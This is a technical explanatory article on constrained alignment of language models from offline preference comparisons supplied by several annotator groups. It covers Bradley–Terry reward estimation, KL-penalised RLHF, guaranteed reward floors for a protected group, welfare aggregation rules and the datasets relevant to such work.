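# Constrained alignment from offline preference data with several annotator groups

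## The problem and the concepts it uses

Constrained alignment means training a language model to serve one group of people as well as it can while guaranteeing a second group some minimum. A criterion such as safety can take the place of either group. In the offline version, the trainer has a fixed set of comparisons, in which members of each group have marked which of two responses they prefer, and cannot collect more during training. Latham and Moharrami (2026) state the problem in its simplest form, with one group to serve and one to protect, in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*.

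Ordinary preference training doesn't provide such a guarantee, because it reduces everyone's choices to a single score. OpenAI had 40 contractors label the data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the model followed the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly those labellers and the researchers themselves. If two groups want different things, a single score blends their preferences, and the blend will tend to favour the group that supplied more labels.

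Most of the difficulty appears in a small example with one prompt and two possible responses, A and B. A might be a brisk answer and B the same answer with warnings. Before training, the model gives each response half the time. The target population, whose satisfaction the trainer wants to maximise, gets a reward of 1 from A and 0 from B. The protected group, whose satisfaction must not fall below a set minimum, gets 0 from A and 1 from B. The trainer sees only the choices people make, not these rewards.

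### From comparisons to rewards

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people for comparisons rather than numerical scores because, in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people struggled to score consistently and comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are noisy too. When these researchers picked the best of four short texts themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

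A statistical model of the choices therefore has to allow for inconsistency. The usual approach supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a latent reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes directly, and that a larger gap in reward makes the choice more predictable. The Bradley–Terry model gives this idea an exact form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

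The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. Chess ratings use the same formula with a different scale.

In the two-response case the gap is 1 for both groups, so each group chooses its favourite with probability 0.73. Out of a hundred comparisons, members of the target population would choose A about 73 times, and members of the protected group would choose B about 73 times. Someone who saw only the labels could invert the formula to recover a gap of about 1 in each direction. Latham and Moharrami use the term preference oracle for a source of labels modelled in this way with its own reward function, such as an annotator group or a judging criterion.

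The model has two limits. First, it is an assumption about people, and Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, point out that complex and diverse preferences can violate it. Second, even where the model holds, pairwise data identify only reward differences, not the level of anyone's reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Rewards of 11 and 10, for example, produce the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0. Not knowing the level matters a good deal for a guaranteed minimum but hardly at all for ordinary training, where Ouyang and colleagues simply shifted their scores so that the demonstrations written by their labellers averaged zero.

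### Policies, the usual two stages and the KL penalty

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response y to each prompt x, written π(y | x). A language model is a policy because it assigns probabilities to successive pieces of text, and their product is the probability of the whole response. In the two-response case, a single number p, the probability of A, describes the policy completely.

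The standard way to improve a policy from comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that already follows instructions, usually because they have trained it on examples of good answers. In the first stage of RLHF, they fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is typically a second language model that outputs a single score. In the second stage, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm has commonly been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. For InstructGPT, the first stage used labelled comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and the second used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

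RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. RLHF is used for qualities that no program can check, including style and taste, and these are where groups of people are most likely to differ.

The second stage has a well-known weakness. A reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that pursues its score without restraint will find responses that score well and read badly. The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. That starting model is the reference policy, π₀, and the charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

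KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ rarely gives. A weight η, written β in many papers, sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty in their early work on language models to keep some variety in the responses and to stop the policy from moving to responses where the reward model is no longer valid. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked the labellers to judge only style.

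In the two-response case, suppose the trainer cares only about the target population and sets η = 0.5. Leaving the policy unchanged yields a reward of 0.50 with no penalty. Always giving A yields the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.35, for a net value of 0.65. The best policy gives A 88% of the time, with a reward of 0.88, a penalty of 0.16 and a net value of 0.72. A larger η would keep the best policy closer to an even split, and a smaller η would bring it closer to always giving A.

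### What "offline" rules out

An offline method collects no new labels, but it may still generate new responses. In the offline runs of Ziegler and colleagues, people judged only text from the original model. The policy then trained on about two million new responses, all scored by the reward model rather than by people. In the online runs, labellers also judged responses from the policy as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Other offline methods train only on the labelled pairs, without generating new responses.

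The effect of training without fresh labels depended on the task. For summaries of posts in the TL;DR dataset, labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time, and the offline policy often produced inaccurate summaries. For continuing a passage in a cheerful or a descriptive style, with 5,000 comparisons each, the two policies performed about equally well. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the risk of offline training to a shift in distribution, since the reward model learns from the old policy's responses but then scores the new policy's.

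With two groups, the trainer has two rewards to estimate and can get either one wrong. An error in the target population's reward makes the model less useful, while an error in the protected group's reward can leave that group below its minimum even though every score the trainer sees looks fine. An offline trainer cannot collect more preferences to check.

### The two-oracle problem

Write r₁ for the target population's reward and r₂ for the protected group's. The problem that Latham and Moharrami pose is to choose the policy π that solves the following:

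maximise E_π[r₁] − η · E_x[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))]

subject to E_π[r₂] ≥ J_min.

Here E_π is the average over prompts, drawn from a fixed distribution, and over the policy's responses to them; E_x is the average over prompts alone. The problem is to maximize the target population's average reward, minus the penalty for departing from the reference policy, among policies that give the protected group an average reward of at least J_min, called the floor.

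The trainer tries to maximize the target population's reward, but only needs the protected group's reward to reach the floor. The constraint changes nothing if the policy that is best for the target population already meets the floor, and the problem has no solution if the floor is higher than any policy can reach.

With a floor of 0.4 in the two-response case, A may appear at most 60% of the time, because the protected group's average reward is the probability of B. The policy that was best without a floor gives B only 12% of the time, which leaves the protected group 0.28 short. This shortfall is the constraint violation. The best policy that meets the floor gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Its net value is 0.59, compared with 0.72 for the unconstrained policy, so the guarantee lowers net value by 0.13. This answer is easy to find by hand with one prompt and two responses. In a real problem,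 the usual method attaches a weight, or multiplier, to the protected group's reward and searches for the right value.

The trainer has only a list of records. In Latham and Moharrami's set-up, each record holds a prompt, two responses drawn from the reference policy and one label from each oracle. The trainer must estimate both reward functions from these records, so a policy that exactly meets the estimated floor may well fall below the true one.

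The floor also requires the reward scale to have a fixed zero point, which comparisons cannot supply. Adding 10 to the protected group's reward for both responses would not change its members' choices, but every policy would then clear a floor of 0.4. Latham and Moharrami therefore require the trainer to state the floor, J_min, on the same calibrated scale as the reward it limits.

### The floor is an average over prompts

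Latham and Moharrami say that the constraint guarantees only an expectation over the chosen distribution of prompts, not the result for any single prompt, any single response or a different mix of prompts.

If two prompts are equally common and a policy gives the protected group an average reward of 0.8 on one and 0 on the other, the overall average is 0.4 and the policy meets the floor. But if the second prompt concerns the subject this group cares about most, its members may reasonably feel that they have received nothing. If users send the second prompt three times as often as the first after release, the average falls to 0.2 although the model has not changed. The theory avoids this problem by treating the prompt distribution as known, or by letting a fixed list of prompts define the objective. Latham and Moharrami note that extending the result from such a list to the wider population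 needs further analysis.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) began with a stricter rule, which required the cost, a learned score of harmfulness, to be at or below zero for every response the model might give. It then replaced this rule with a limit on the expected cost, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to enforce the rule for every response. Wei and colleagues give the same reason for the relaxation and list several later papers that adopted it. A language model also normally gives some probability, however small, to almost any string of text, so a single harmful string would be enough to break a rule about every possible response. Available methods can handle a limit on the average cost, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that each response is within the limit.

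### Where the formulation comes from

The mathematics is much older than language models. A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves through a series of states, choosing actions and collecting rewards. A constrained one adds limits on other quantities, such as cost or delay. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, treats the seventh chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markov decision processes as the starting point for the study of additional constraints. Latham and Moharrami also trace this work to 1970, citing Peter Kolesar's model of hospital admissions. Their own problem is a constrained process with only one step, in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action.

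Researchers began applying constrained reinforcement learning to language models in 2023. That July, *BeaverTails* (2023) reported using it on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with a weight on the cost that adjusted automatically during training. In October, Dai and colleagues set out the method in full and described it as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Their work was largely empirical, and they gathered new comparisons between rounds of training. In 2024, Akifumi Wachi and colleagues followed with an offline method and statistical bounds on how far it could miss its target. Latham and Moharrami's contribution is narrower than their title may suggest. They show explicitly how errors in the two estimated rewards, and stopping the optimiser after finitely many steps, affect the policy and whether it meets its floor. They write of a target population and a protected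 group, but their experiment on human-preference data uses safety labels for the first and helpfulness labels for the second.

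## Choosing whose utility to maximise and what to guarantee

A trainer with labels from two groups can pool them, fit one reward model and train on that. In practice, this weights each group by its number of labels, though it looks neutral because nobody has to choose the weights.

### What pooling does to the smaller group

Suppose the target population supplies 90% of the labels in the two-response example and the protected group supplies 10%. The target population picks A 73.1% of the time and the protected group picks it 26.9% of the time, so A wins 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269, or about 68%, of all comparisons. Inverting the logistic function gives a single reward gap of about 0.78 in favour of A. This matches neither group's true gap, which is 1 in favour of A for the target population and 1 in favour of B for the protected group.

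Training can then magnify the imbalance. Under a KL penalty with weight η, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward / η) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At η = 1, the protected group's response B gets probability 0.32, which is also its share of the winning labels. With the same labels, lowering η to 0.1 reduces that probability to about 0.0004, or roughly one answer in 2,300.

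With more than two responses, pooling everyone's labels follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each response by the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model of the pooled labels ranks responses this way if data are unlimited and every response can have its own score. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the rule favours responses that most people find tolerable over those that a smaller number strongly want. Real reward models share parameters across responses, which can produce worse rankings. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. They also note that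 many developers replace the labels on each pair with a majority vote before fitting a model. In the example, a large panel would vote for A almost every time, so the protected group's choices would disappear from the data.

Pooled labels also carry little information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the poorer ones badly. The same problem appears in the two-response example if B is worth 10 to the protected group instead of 1. The average reward across the whole population then favours B by 0.1, but the pooled reward still favours A by 0.65.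 This is because the protected group already chose B most of the time, and a stronger preference can at most make them choose it every time.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large this loss can be. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained policy. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter β describes how strongly people's choices depend on them. For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β when the policy is not constrained to stay near the reference, and it can grow exponentially in β when it is. No method can guarantee distortion below about β/2 from one comparison per person. Part of the difficulty is that these labels are anonymous. A trainer who knows which group produced each label can estimate a reward for each group, although people within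 a group will still differ.

Experiments support this, but most of them use simulated annotators. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with conflicting tastes and fitted one reward model to the pooled labels. With equal numbers from each group, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second, accuracy for the smaller group fell below the 50% expected from guessing, to 49% at a ratio of 2 to 1 and 42% at 10 to 1. Accuracy for the larger group at 10 to 1 was 72%.

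*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, August 2026) is weaker evidence than its title implies. The researchers programmed 60 raters, in three groups of 20, to prefer concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A single logistic regression on text embeddings matched 46.9% of the raters' choices. Sorting the data into three clusters and fitting a separate model to each raised this to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

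Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the failure to a majority dominating two minorities. But their three groups had equal numbers of raters, so group size is an unlikely explanation. A simpler explanation is that one model cannot fit three sets of conflicting preferences, whatever the groups' sizes. The researchers also did not train a policy, so we can't tell from the study what responses anyone would have received.

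### Combining two rewards

Let u₁ and u₂ be the average rewards of the target population and the protected group under a policy, and let K be the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy. In the original example, if the policy gives A with probability p, then u₁ = p and u₂ = 1 − p.

A weighted sum is the objective closest to ordinary training:

maximise w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ − ηK.

If the weights match population shares, this is the utilitarian objective, in which everyone counts equally. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that widely accepted axioms justify it for a population whose members want different things. It adds up rewards, whereas pooling adds up choices, so it would favour B in the Pell Grant version of the example. In the original version, it offers the protected group almost nothing. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give B a probability of 31% at η = 1 and 0.03% at η = 0.1. Weights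 of 0.6 and 0.4 raise these to 45% and 12%. The protected group's weight fixes how much its reward counts, but the reward it receives also depends on the rest of the problem.

Max-min welfare looks only at whichever group is worse off:

maximise min(u₁, u₂) − ηK.

MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses this egalitarian rule. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest estimated reward and updates the policy in that group's favour. In the two-response example, this gives an even split at any η, however few labels the protected group supplied. In one test with GPT-4 as the judge, the max-min model beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A model trained on pooled labels, with equal numbers from each group, beat the starting model 56.0% and 52.0% of the time. The test used only 50 prompts, so the 1.5-point difference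 for the first group means little.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea without a separate reward model. They train the policy directly on comparisons and minimise the loss of the group whose choices it fits worst:

minimise max over groups g of −E_g[log σ(η · h)],

where h is the log of π/π₀ for the preferred response minus the log of π/π₀ for the rejected one. They also put the group's name in the prompt. If the model knows who is asking, it can give A to one group and B to the other, and the conflict in the example disappears. If it doesn't know, the answer is again an even split.

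Ramesh and colleagues tested a squared-loss version of the method on a small open model, Gemma-2B, using real people's survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the worst group's loss and narrowed the differences between countries, although the task was to pick a multiple-choice answer rather than write one. The method has little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally easy to learn. A high loss also doesn't always mean that a group has been neglected, because a group whose members answer inconsistently will have a high loss under any policy.

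The main objection to max-min is that it allows any loss to the better-off group if the worse-off group gains even slightly. Ramesh and colleagues concede that it may be too conservative and lower average performance. It also depends on a good estimate of the worse-off group's reward. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) reran the film-review experiment from the MaxMin-RLHF paper with a shrinking minority, which approached parity only when it made up about 20% of the population. Their method learns features common to all groups from the whole dataset, which leaves less to estimate from the minority's few labels.

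Nash welfare, which comes from bargaining theory, multiplies the groups' gains. With a KL penalty, it is easiest to write the product as a sum of logarithms:

maximise log(u₁ − z₁) + log(u₂ − z₂) − ηK,

where z₁ and z₂ are the levels from which each group's gains count. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The average is the same, but the Nash product is 4 for the first and 3 for the second. The rule therefore leans towards equality without ignoring the better-off group. In the two-response example, with each zero set at the group's worst response, it too produces an even split.

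*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) places all these rules in one family, governed by a number α. The rule maximises the sum of utilities at α = 1 and their product at α = 0, and it approaches leximin as α falls towards minus infinity. Leximin raises the worst-off party first and uses the next worst-off to break ties, though Zhong and colleagues optimise only the minimum. They apply the Nash product to each response separately, with a policy that always gives the same response to a given prompt. Response A then scores 1 × 0 and response B scores 0 × 1, so they tie at zero. Their version rewards compromise only when some single response is a compromise, such as a response C worth 0.9 to both groups.

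Their analysis also puts a price on serving more parties. Suppose there are M parties with n comparisons each, and their rewards depend on d features through r shared directions, where r is much smaller than d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the best one by no more than a constant times

M · C* · √( r²/n + (d r² log d + r log(M/δ)) / (Mn) ).

C* is large when the comparisons provide little information about the responses that matter. Zhong and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce the shortfall below the order of M · C · √(r/n), where C is the largest C* allowed. If everything else is fixed, doubling the number of parties requires about four times as many comparisons from each to keep the same guarantee.

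The utilitarian rule needs good data only about the best policy's responses. For Nash and leximin welfare, Zhong and colleagues also need data about each party's worst responses, because these set the zero point of that party's utility. Such data is hard to get in offline training, since a decent reference policy rarely produces terrible answers.

A floor treats the groups differently by design. In this notation, the two-oracle problem is:

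maximise u₁ − ηK subject to u₂ ≥ J_min.

The target population gets everything beyond the protected group's minimum. With the floor of 0.4, B appears 40% of the time whether η is 1 or 0.1.

| Rule | Probability of B at η = 1 | Probability of B at η = 0.1 | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels, 90:10 | 32% | 0.04% | Nothing explicit; label counts act as weights |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 and 0.1 | 31% | 0.03% | Weights and a common unit of reward |
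| Weighted sum, 0.6 and 0.4 | 45% | 12% | Weights and a common unit of reward |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | A common unit and a common zero |
| Nash, zero at worst response | 50% | 50% | A zero for each group |
| Floor of 0.4 | 40% | 40% | The floor and a zero for the protected group |

These rules may differ less in practice than in a case of pure conflict. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bakker and colleagues in which utilitarian, Nash and leximin rules earned similar ratings, both on average and from the participants who dissented most. Zhong and colleagues regard this result as specific to that dataset.

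### Who justifies the number

The obvious objection to a floor is that someone has to justify its value. Preference comparisons can't establish whether it should be 0.4 or 0.3, and Latham and Moharrami say that the protected-group interpretation requires a justified threshold. A developer could also choose a floor that the unconstrained model already meets and announce a guarantee that requires no change to the model.

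One reply is that every other rule involves a similar, implicit choice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining different preferences is value-neutral, and proposes adapting models to individual users instead. Personalization works for tone or level of detail, but not when the model cannot tell who is asking or when what other people are told affects the protected group. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends a separate annotation process for each dimension of quality, but leaves open how much each should count in training.

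Max-min assumes that a reward of 0.5 means the same thing to both groups, even though it appears to need no number. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) explains why a shared rating scale cannot ensure this. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. Comparisons have a similar problem, because the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a reward gap from how consistently people choose, and Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in how closely their choices track their preferences. Suppose members of the protected group care as much as before but label in a hurry, and choose B only 60% of the time. Their estimated reward gap falls from 1 to 0.41. At η = 0.1, a sum with equal weights would then give B a probability of 5% instead of 50%.

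This reply shows that a floor is no more arbitrary than the alternatives, but it doesn't justify any particular floor. A better argument for using a floor is that the trainer never has to compare one group's reward with the other's. A trainer who changes the units of r₂ must change J_min to match, but needn't know how many units of r₂ are worth one unit of r₁. The judgement is also explicit, as a single number that members of the protected group can dispute.

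### The missing zero

The number also needs a zero point, which comparisons cannot supply. The unknown shift can even differ from one prompt to the next. If b(x) is any function of the prompt alone, then for two responses a and a′ to the same prompt,

[r₂(x, a) + b(x)] − [r₂(x, a′) + b(x)] = r₂(x, a) − r₂(x, a′).

We therefore can't learn b(x) from comparisons, however many we collect, even though adding it to r₂ shifts the protected group's average reward under every policy by the average of b(x).

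In the two-response example at η = 0.5, the floor of 0.4 binds. Adding 0.3 to both of the protected group's rewards raises the score of the unconstrained policy, which gives B 12% of the time, to 0.42, so it already meets the floor. Subtracting 0.7 instead makes the floor impossible to meet, because a policy that always gives B scores only 0.3. The same labels are consistent with all three sets of rewards, so we can't tell from them whether the floor binds, has no effect or is impossible to meet.

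Because b(x) can vary from prompt to prompt, a single correction may also stop being accurate when the mix of prompts changes. If b is +1 on one prompt and −1 on another, the errors cancel when the prompts are equally common. If users send the first prompt three times as often as the second, the errors add 0.5 to every policy's score.

Weighted sums avoid this problem because adding a constant to every policy's score doesn't change which policy is best. Max-min is still affected. If we add 1 to both of the protected group's rewards, the target population becomes the worse-off group under every policy, so max-min returns the policy that is best for the target population. Nash welfare avoids the problem if each group's zero is the reward of its worst response, since b(x) then shifts the zero too.

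Latham and Moharrami rule out such shifts in their model by assuming that differences between response features identify every parameter of the reward. This fixes a zero for the reward, but that zero follows from how the features describe a response and doesn't indicate what members of the group would find acceptable.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes earlier RLHF work that used a simpler convention, subtracting the reward of a reference response either written by a person or sampled from the starting model. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* suggests that showing annotators a correct and an incorrect translation might give them common endpoints. Equivalents are harder to think of for advice on a divorce or a political question. Asking group members whether a single response is acceptable would give a more meaningful zero, but their answers would be a different kind of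 label from a comparison.

### A floor relative to the reference policy

Another solution is to measure the protected group's reward from where it stood before training:

E_π[r₂] − E_π₀[r₂] ≥ Δ_min.

Any b(x) appears in both averages and cancels. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this form for safety, requiring the trained model to beat the reference model by a chosen margin. They prefer it partly because such shifts don't affect it and partly because they can train from preference data without a separate reward model.

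Subtracting the reference policy's average reward from an absolute floor gives the corresponding margin over that policy, so Huang and colleagues call the two forms mathematically equivalent. The conversion requires knowing the reference policy's average on the absolute scale, which comparisons don't provide. A trainer with only comparison data can therefore specify a margin but not an absolute floor.

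An absolute floor and a margin over the reference policy also protect a group differently. In the two-response example, the reference policy gives the protected group 0.5, so an absolute floor of 0.4 allows the group to lose up to 0.1. A margin of zero, or "no worse than before", would rule out any improvement for the target population, because every gain for one group is a loss for the other. If the reference policy instead gave B, the protected group's preferred response, only 5% of the time, a margin of +0.1 would raise this to 15%. The trainer could truthfully report an improvement, although the group would still rarely get the response it prefers. An absolute floor of 0.4 would still require 40%.

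A relative floor is therefore most convincing when the reference policy already treats the group tolerably. The guarantee can also change when a developer starts from a newer model, even if the margin stays the same. The margin's units are still abstract, so some methods instead constrain the probability that people prefer the new response to the old one.

### Averages and individual prompts

Both kinds of floor apply to an average over prompts, so they reduce the target population's utility less than a floor on every prompt would. Suppose two prompts are equally common. The protected group gains 1 from answer B on each. The target population gains 1 from answer A on the first prompt but only 0.1 on the second.

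If we ignore the KL penalty, we can give the protected group an average of 0.4 with the smallest loss to the target population by answering the second prompt with B 80% of the time and never answering the first with B. This lowers the target population's average reward by 0.04. A floor of 0.4 on each prompt separately would lower it by 0.22. Under the average floor, though, members of the protected group who send the first prompt never get the answer they want.

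Max-min objectives usually average over prompts too, so they share this weakness. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, for each prompt no other response would give every party at least as much utility while making one party substantially better off. This guarantees efficiency but doesn't guarantee each party a minimum utility. In the two-response example, always answering with A would meet this condition, because any switch to B harms the target population.

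### Groups of people and criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the same theory to groups of people and to criteria such as safety. One of their examples is a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Pooling the two kinds of label blends the criteria, just as pooling labels from two populations blends their interests.

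The arguments for each rule carry over less easily from groups to criteria. Max-min has a moral basis when two groups of people have competing preferences about a model's behaviour. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no claim to equal treatment, so that argument gives no reason to raise whichever scores lower. A floor suits a criterion better, since people are used to products having to meet safety standards before anyone considers their usefulness. Several criteria or groups can each have a floor, although those floors may conflict.

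Members of the same group can disagree. Halpern and colleagues show that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that splits evenly between strong, opposite preferences. Knowing who belongs to the protected group doesn't help if its own members are split this way. The group's average reward may then meet the guaranteed minimum while half of its members get responses they strongly dislike. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish indifference from an even split.

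Confusing criteria with people also makes the experimental evidence look stronger than it is. Chakraborty and colleagues ran an experiment on film reviews, which Mukherjee and colleagues repeated. The "majority" was a sentiment classifier that scored positive reviews higher, and the "minority" was a rule that scored short ones higher. Such a test can show whether an algorithm balances two scores, but not whether members of a real minority would notice the difference or think the balance fair.

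## Collecting comparisons from each group

A trainer who wants separate rewards for two groups has to know which group produced each label. The trainer must also decide whether both groups label the same responses, and whether people compare responses in pairs or judge them one at a time. These decisions limit which training methods can be used later.

### Shared pairs, separate pairs and safety labels

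In the simplest design, every oracle labels the same pairs. Latham and Moharrami assume this design, as do MODPO and C-DPO. These two methods extend direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Shared pairs let the trainer count how often the groups disagree, but each group must label every pair, including pairs on subjects that matter to only one group.

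Other methods let each group judge its own prompts and responses. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran et al., 2024) trains a model on reward data and safety data one after the other, in either order, so the two datasets need not share prompts. Either dataset can also consist of single responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. A trainer can then reuse old data, or let each group write prompts about its own concerns. But if the two datasets show different preferences, it is harder to tell whether the groups disagree or simply judged different material.

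Another option is to combine comparisons with binary safety labels. In the data that Dai and colleagues use, annotators rank two responses for helpfulness and again for harmlessness, and each response is also labeled safe or unsafe. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) drops the harmlessness ranking because such comparisons are scarce and expensive. The method needs only reward comparisons and a safe or unsafe label for each item, but it was tested on continuous control tasks, not on language models.

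Binary labels also help set a zero point, which comparisons alone don't provide. Training pushes the learned cost above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones, so a cost of zero means the response is borderline. Acceptability labels from a protected group could set the zero point for that group's floor in the same way.

When two oracles label the same pair, their labels will often be correlated. A garbled response will probably lose under both, and if one person gives both labels, a single misreading can affect both. This doesn't weaken Latham and Moharrami's basic guarantees, because they estimate each reward only from the corresponding oracle's labels and bound each error separately. If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability that at least one fails is at most 5%, whether or not the failures are independent.

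The two remaining conditions are that each oracle's labels, taken on their own, follow the Bradley–Terry model and that different records are independent. Real data often don't fully meet the second condition. Someone who labels 500 pairs has the same personal tendencies throughout, so those labels provide less information about a group than one label from each of 500 members.

### PKU-SafeRLHF

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the same pairs of answers. It reports 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 preference records. The safety labels cover 19 categories of harm, from insults to human trafficking, and three levels of severity. The dataset also includes single overall preferences, for which annotators weighed helpfulness and harmlessness together.

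Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts. The researchers gave them examples and safety guidelines for each category and asked for questions that would break the guidelines, in order of increasing severity. Three small models, all trained on the Alpaca instruction data, wrote the responses. For each prompt, the researchers generated one response and ten candidates for the second, kept the three candidates least similar to the first response, removed any that were garbled and picked one of those that remained at random.

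Twenty-eight full-time annotators labelled the data. GPT-4 suggested labels with reasons, and the annotators made the final judgement. They agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time and with the researchers 83.8% of the time. The first figure is hard to interpret because people who have just read a suggestion are more likely to agree with it.

The annotation guidelines define the two criteria as follows:

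- **Better** means more accurate, then more informative for its length, then closer to the instructions. Safety doesn't count. In one example, two responses both explain how to steal corporate secrets, and the shorter one is better because it gives the same information in fewer words.
- **Safer** means less likely to lead to harm when the annotator considers the question and the response together. A refusal to answer a dangerous question is therefore safe. Annotators must choose the safer response even when both have the same level of severity.

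The same response can still be better on both criteria. When a user asked how to bribe an official without leaving evidence, annotators judged the response that recommended a lawyer both more helpful and safer than the one that explained how to pay the bribe.

Researchers can use PKU-SafeRLHF to test whether a method keeps one criterion above a minimum while improving another, but not to test a welfare guarantee to a group of people. Latham and Moharrami note that such a guarantee requires preferences from an identified group, whereas the same team supplied both sets of labels in this dataset.

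The guidelines make the dataset even less suitable for studying groups, because annotators must set aside highly subjective questions, including comparisons that depend only on personal preference. Two populations would be most likely to differ on these questions. The mix of prompts is also unusual, since so many of them invite harmful answers. A floor on average reward over these prompts would guarantee little about the average over the questions people ask on an ordinary day.

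### Datasets that record who the annotators are

*PRISM-X* (2026) notes that few datasets have the features needed to learn personal preferences, and uses one that does, PRISM. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 each from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics and rated up to four opening responses on a scale from 1 to 100. A trainer can convert these ratings into comparisons.

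The groups ranked the models differently. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a good deal. Differences in topic may also explain some of it, although people still disagreed when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

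Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting one part of the US sample choose a model for everyone. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to choose better models for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100 did, but non-white participants were worse off. An average over the whole population would have hidden that loss, which is the kind a floor is meant to prevent.

PRISM could supply both r₁ and r₂, with separate prompts for each group, but small groups would provide few comparisons. A group that makes up a tenth of the US sample has about 30 members. At the dataset's median of 19 comparisons and six conversations per person, they would provide roughly 570 comparisons from 180 conversations.

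DICES, a dataset from Google and two British universities, has the opposite strengths. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 US raters judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, and kept the ratings of 104 after quality checks. They recruited by age and ethnicity, and the final pool had 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 13 multiracial and 25 white raters. A second set covers 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in the US and India.

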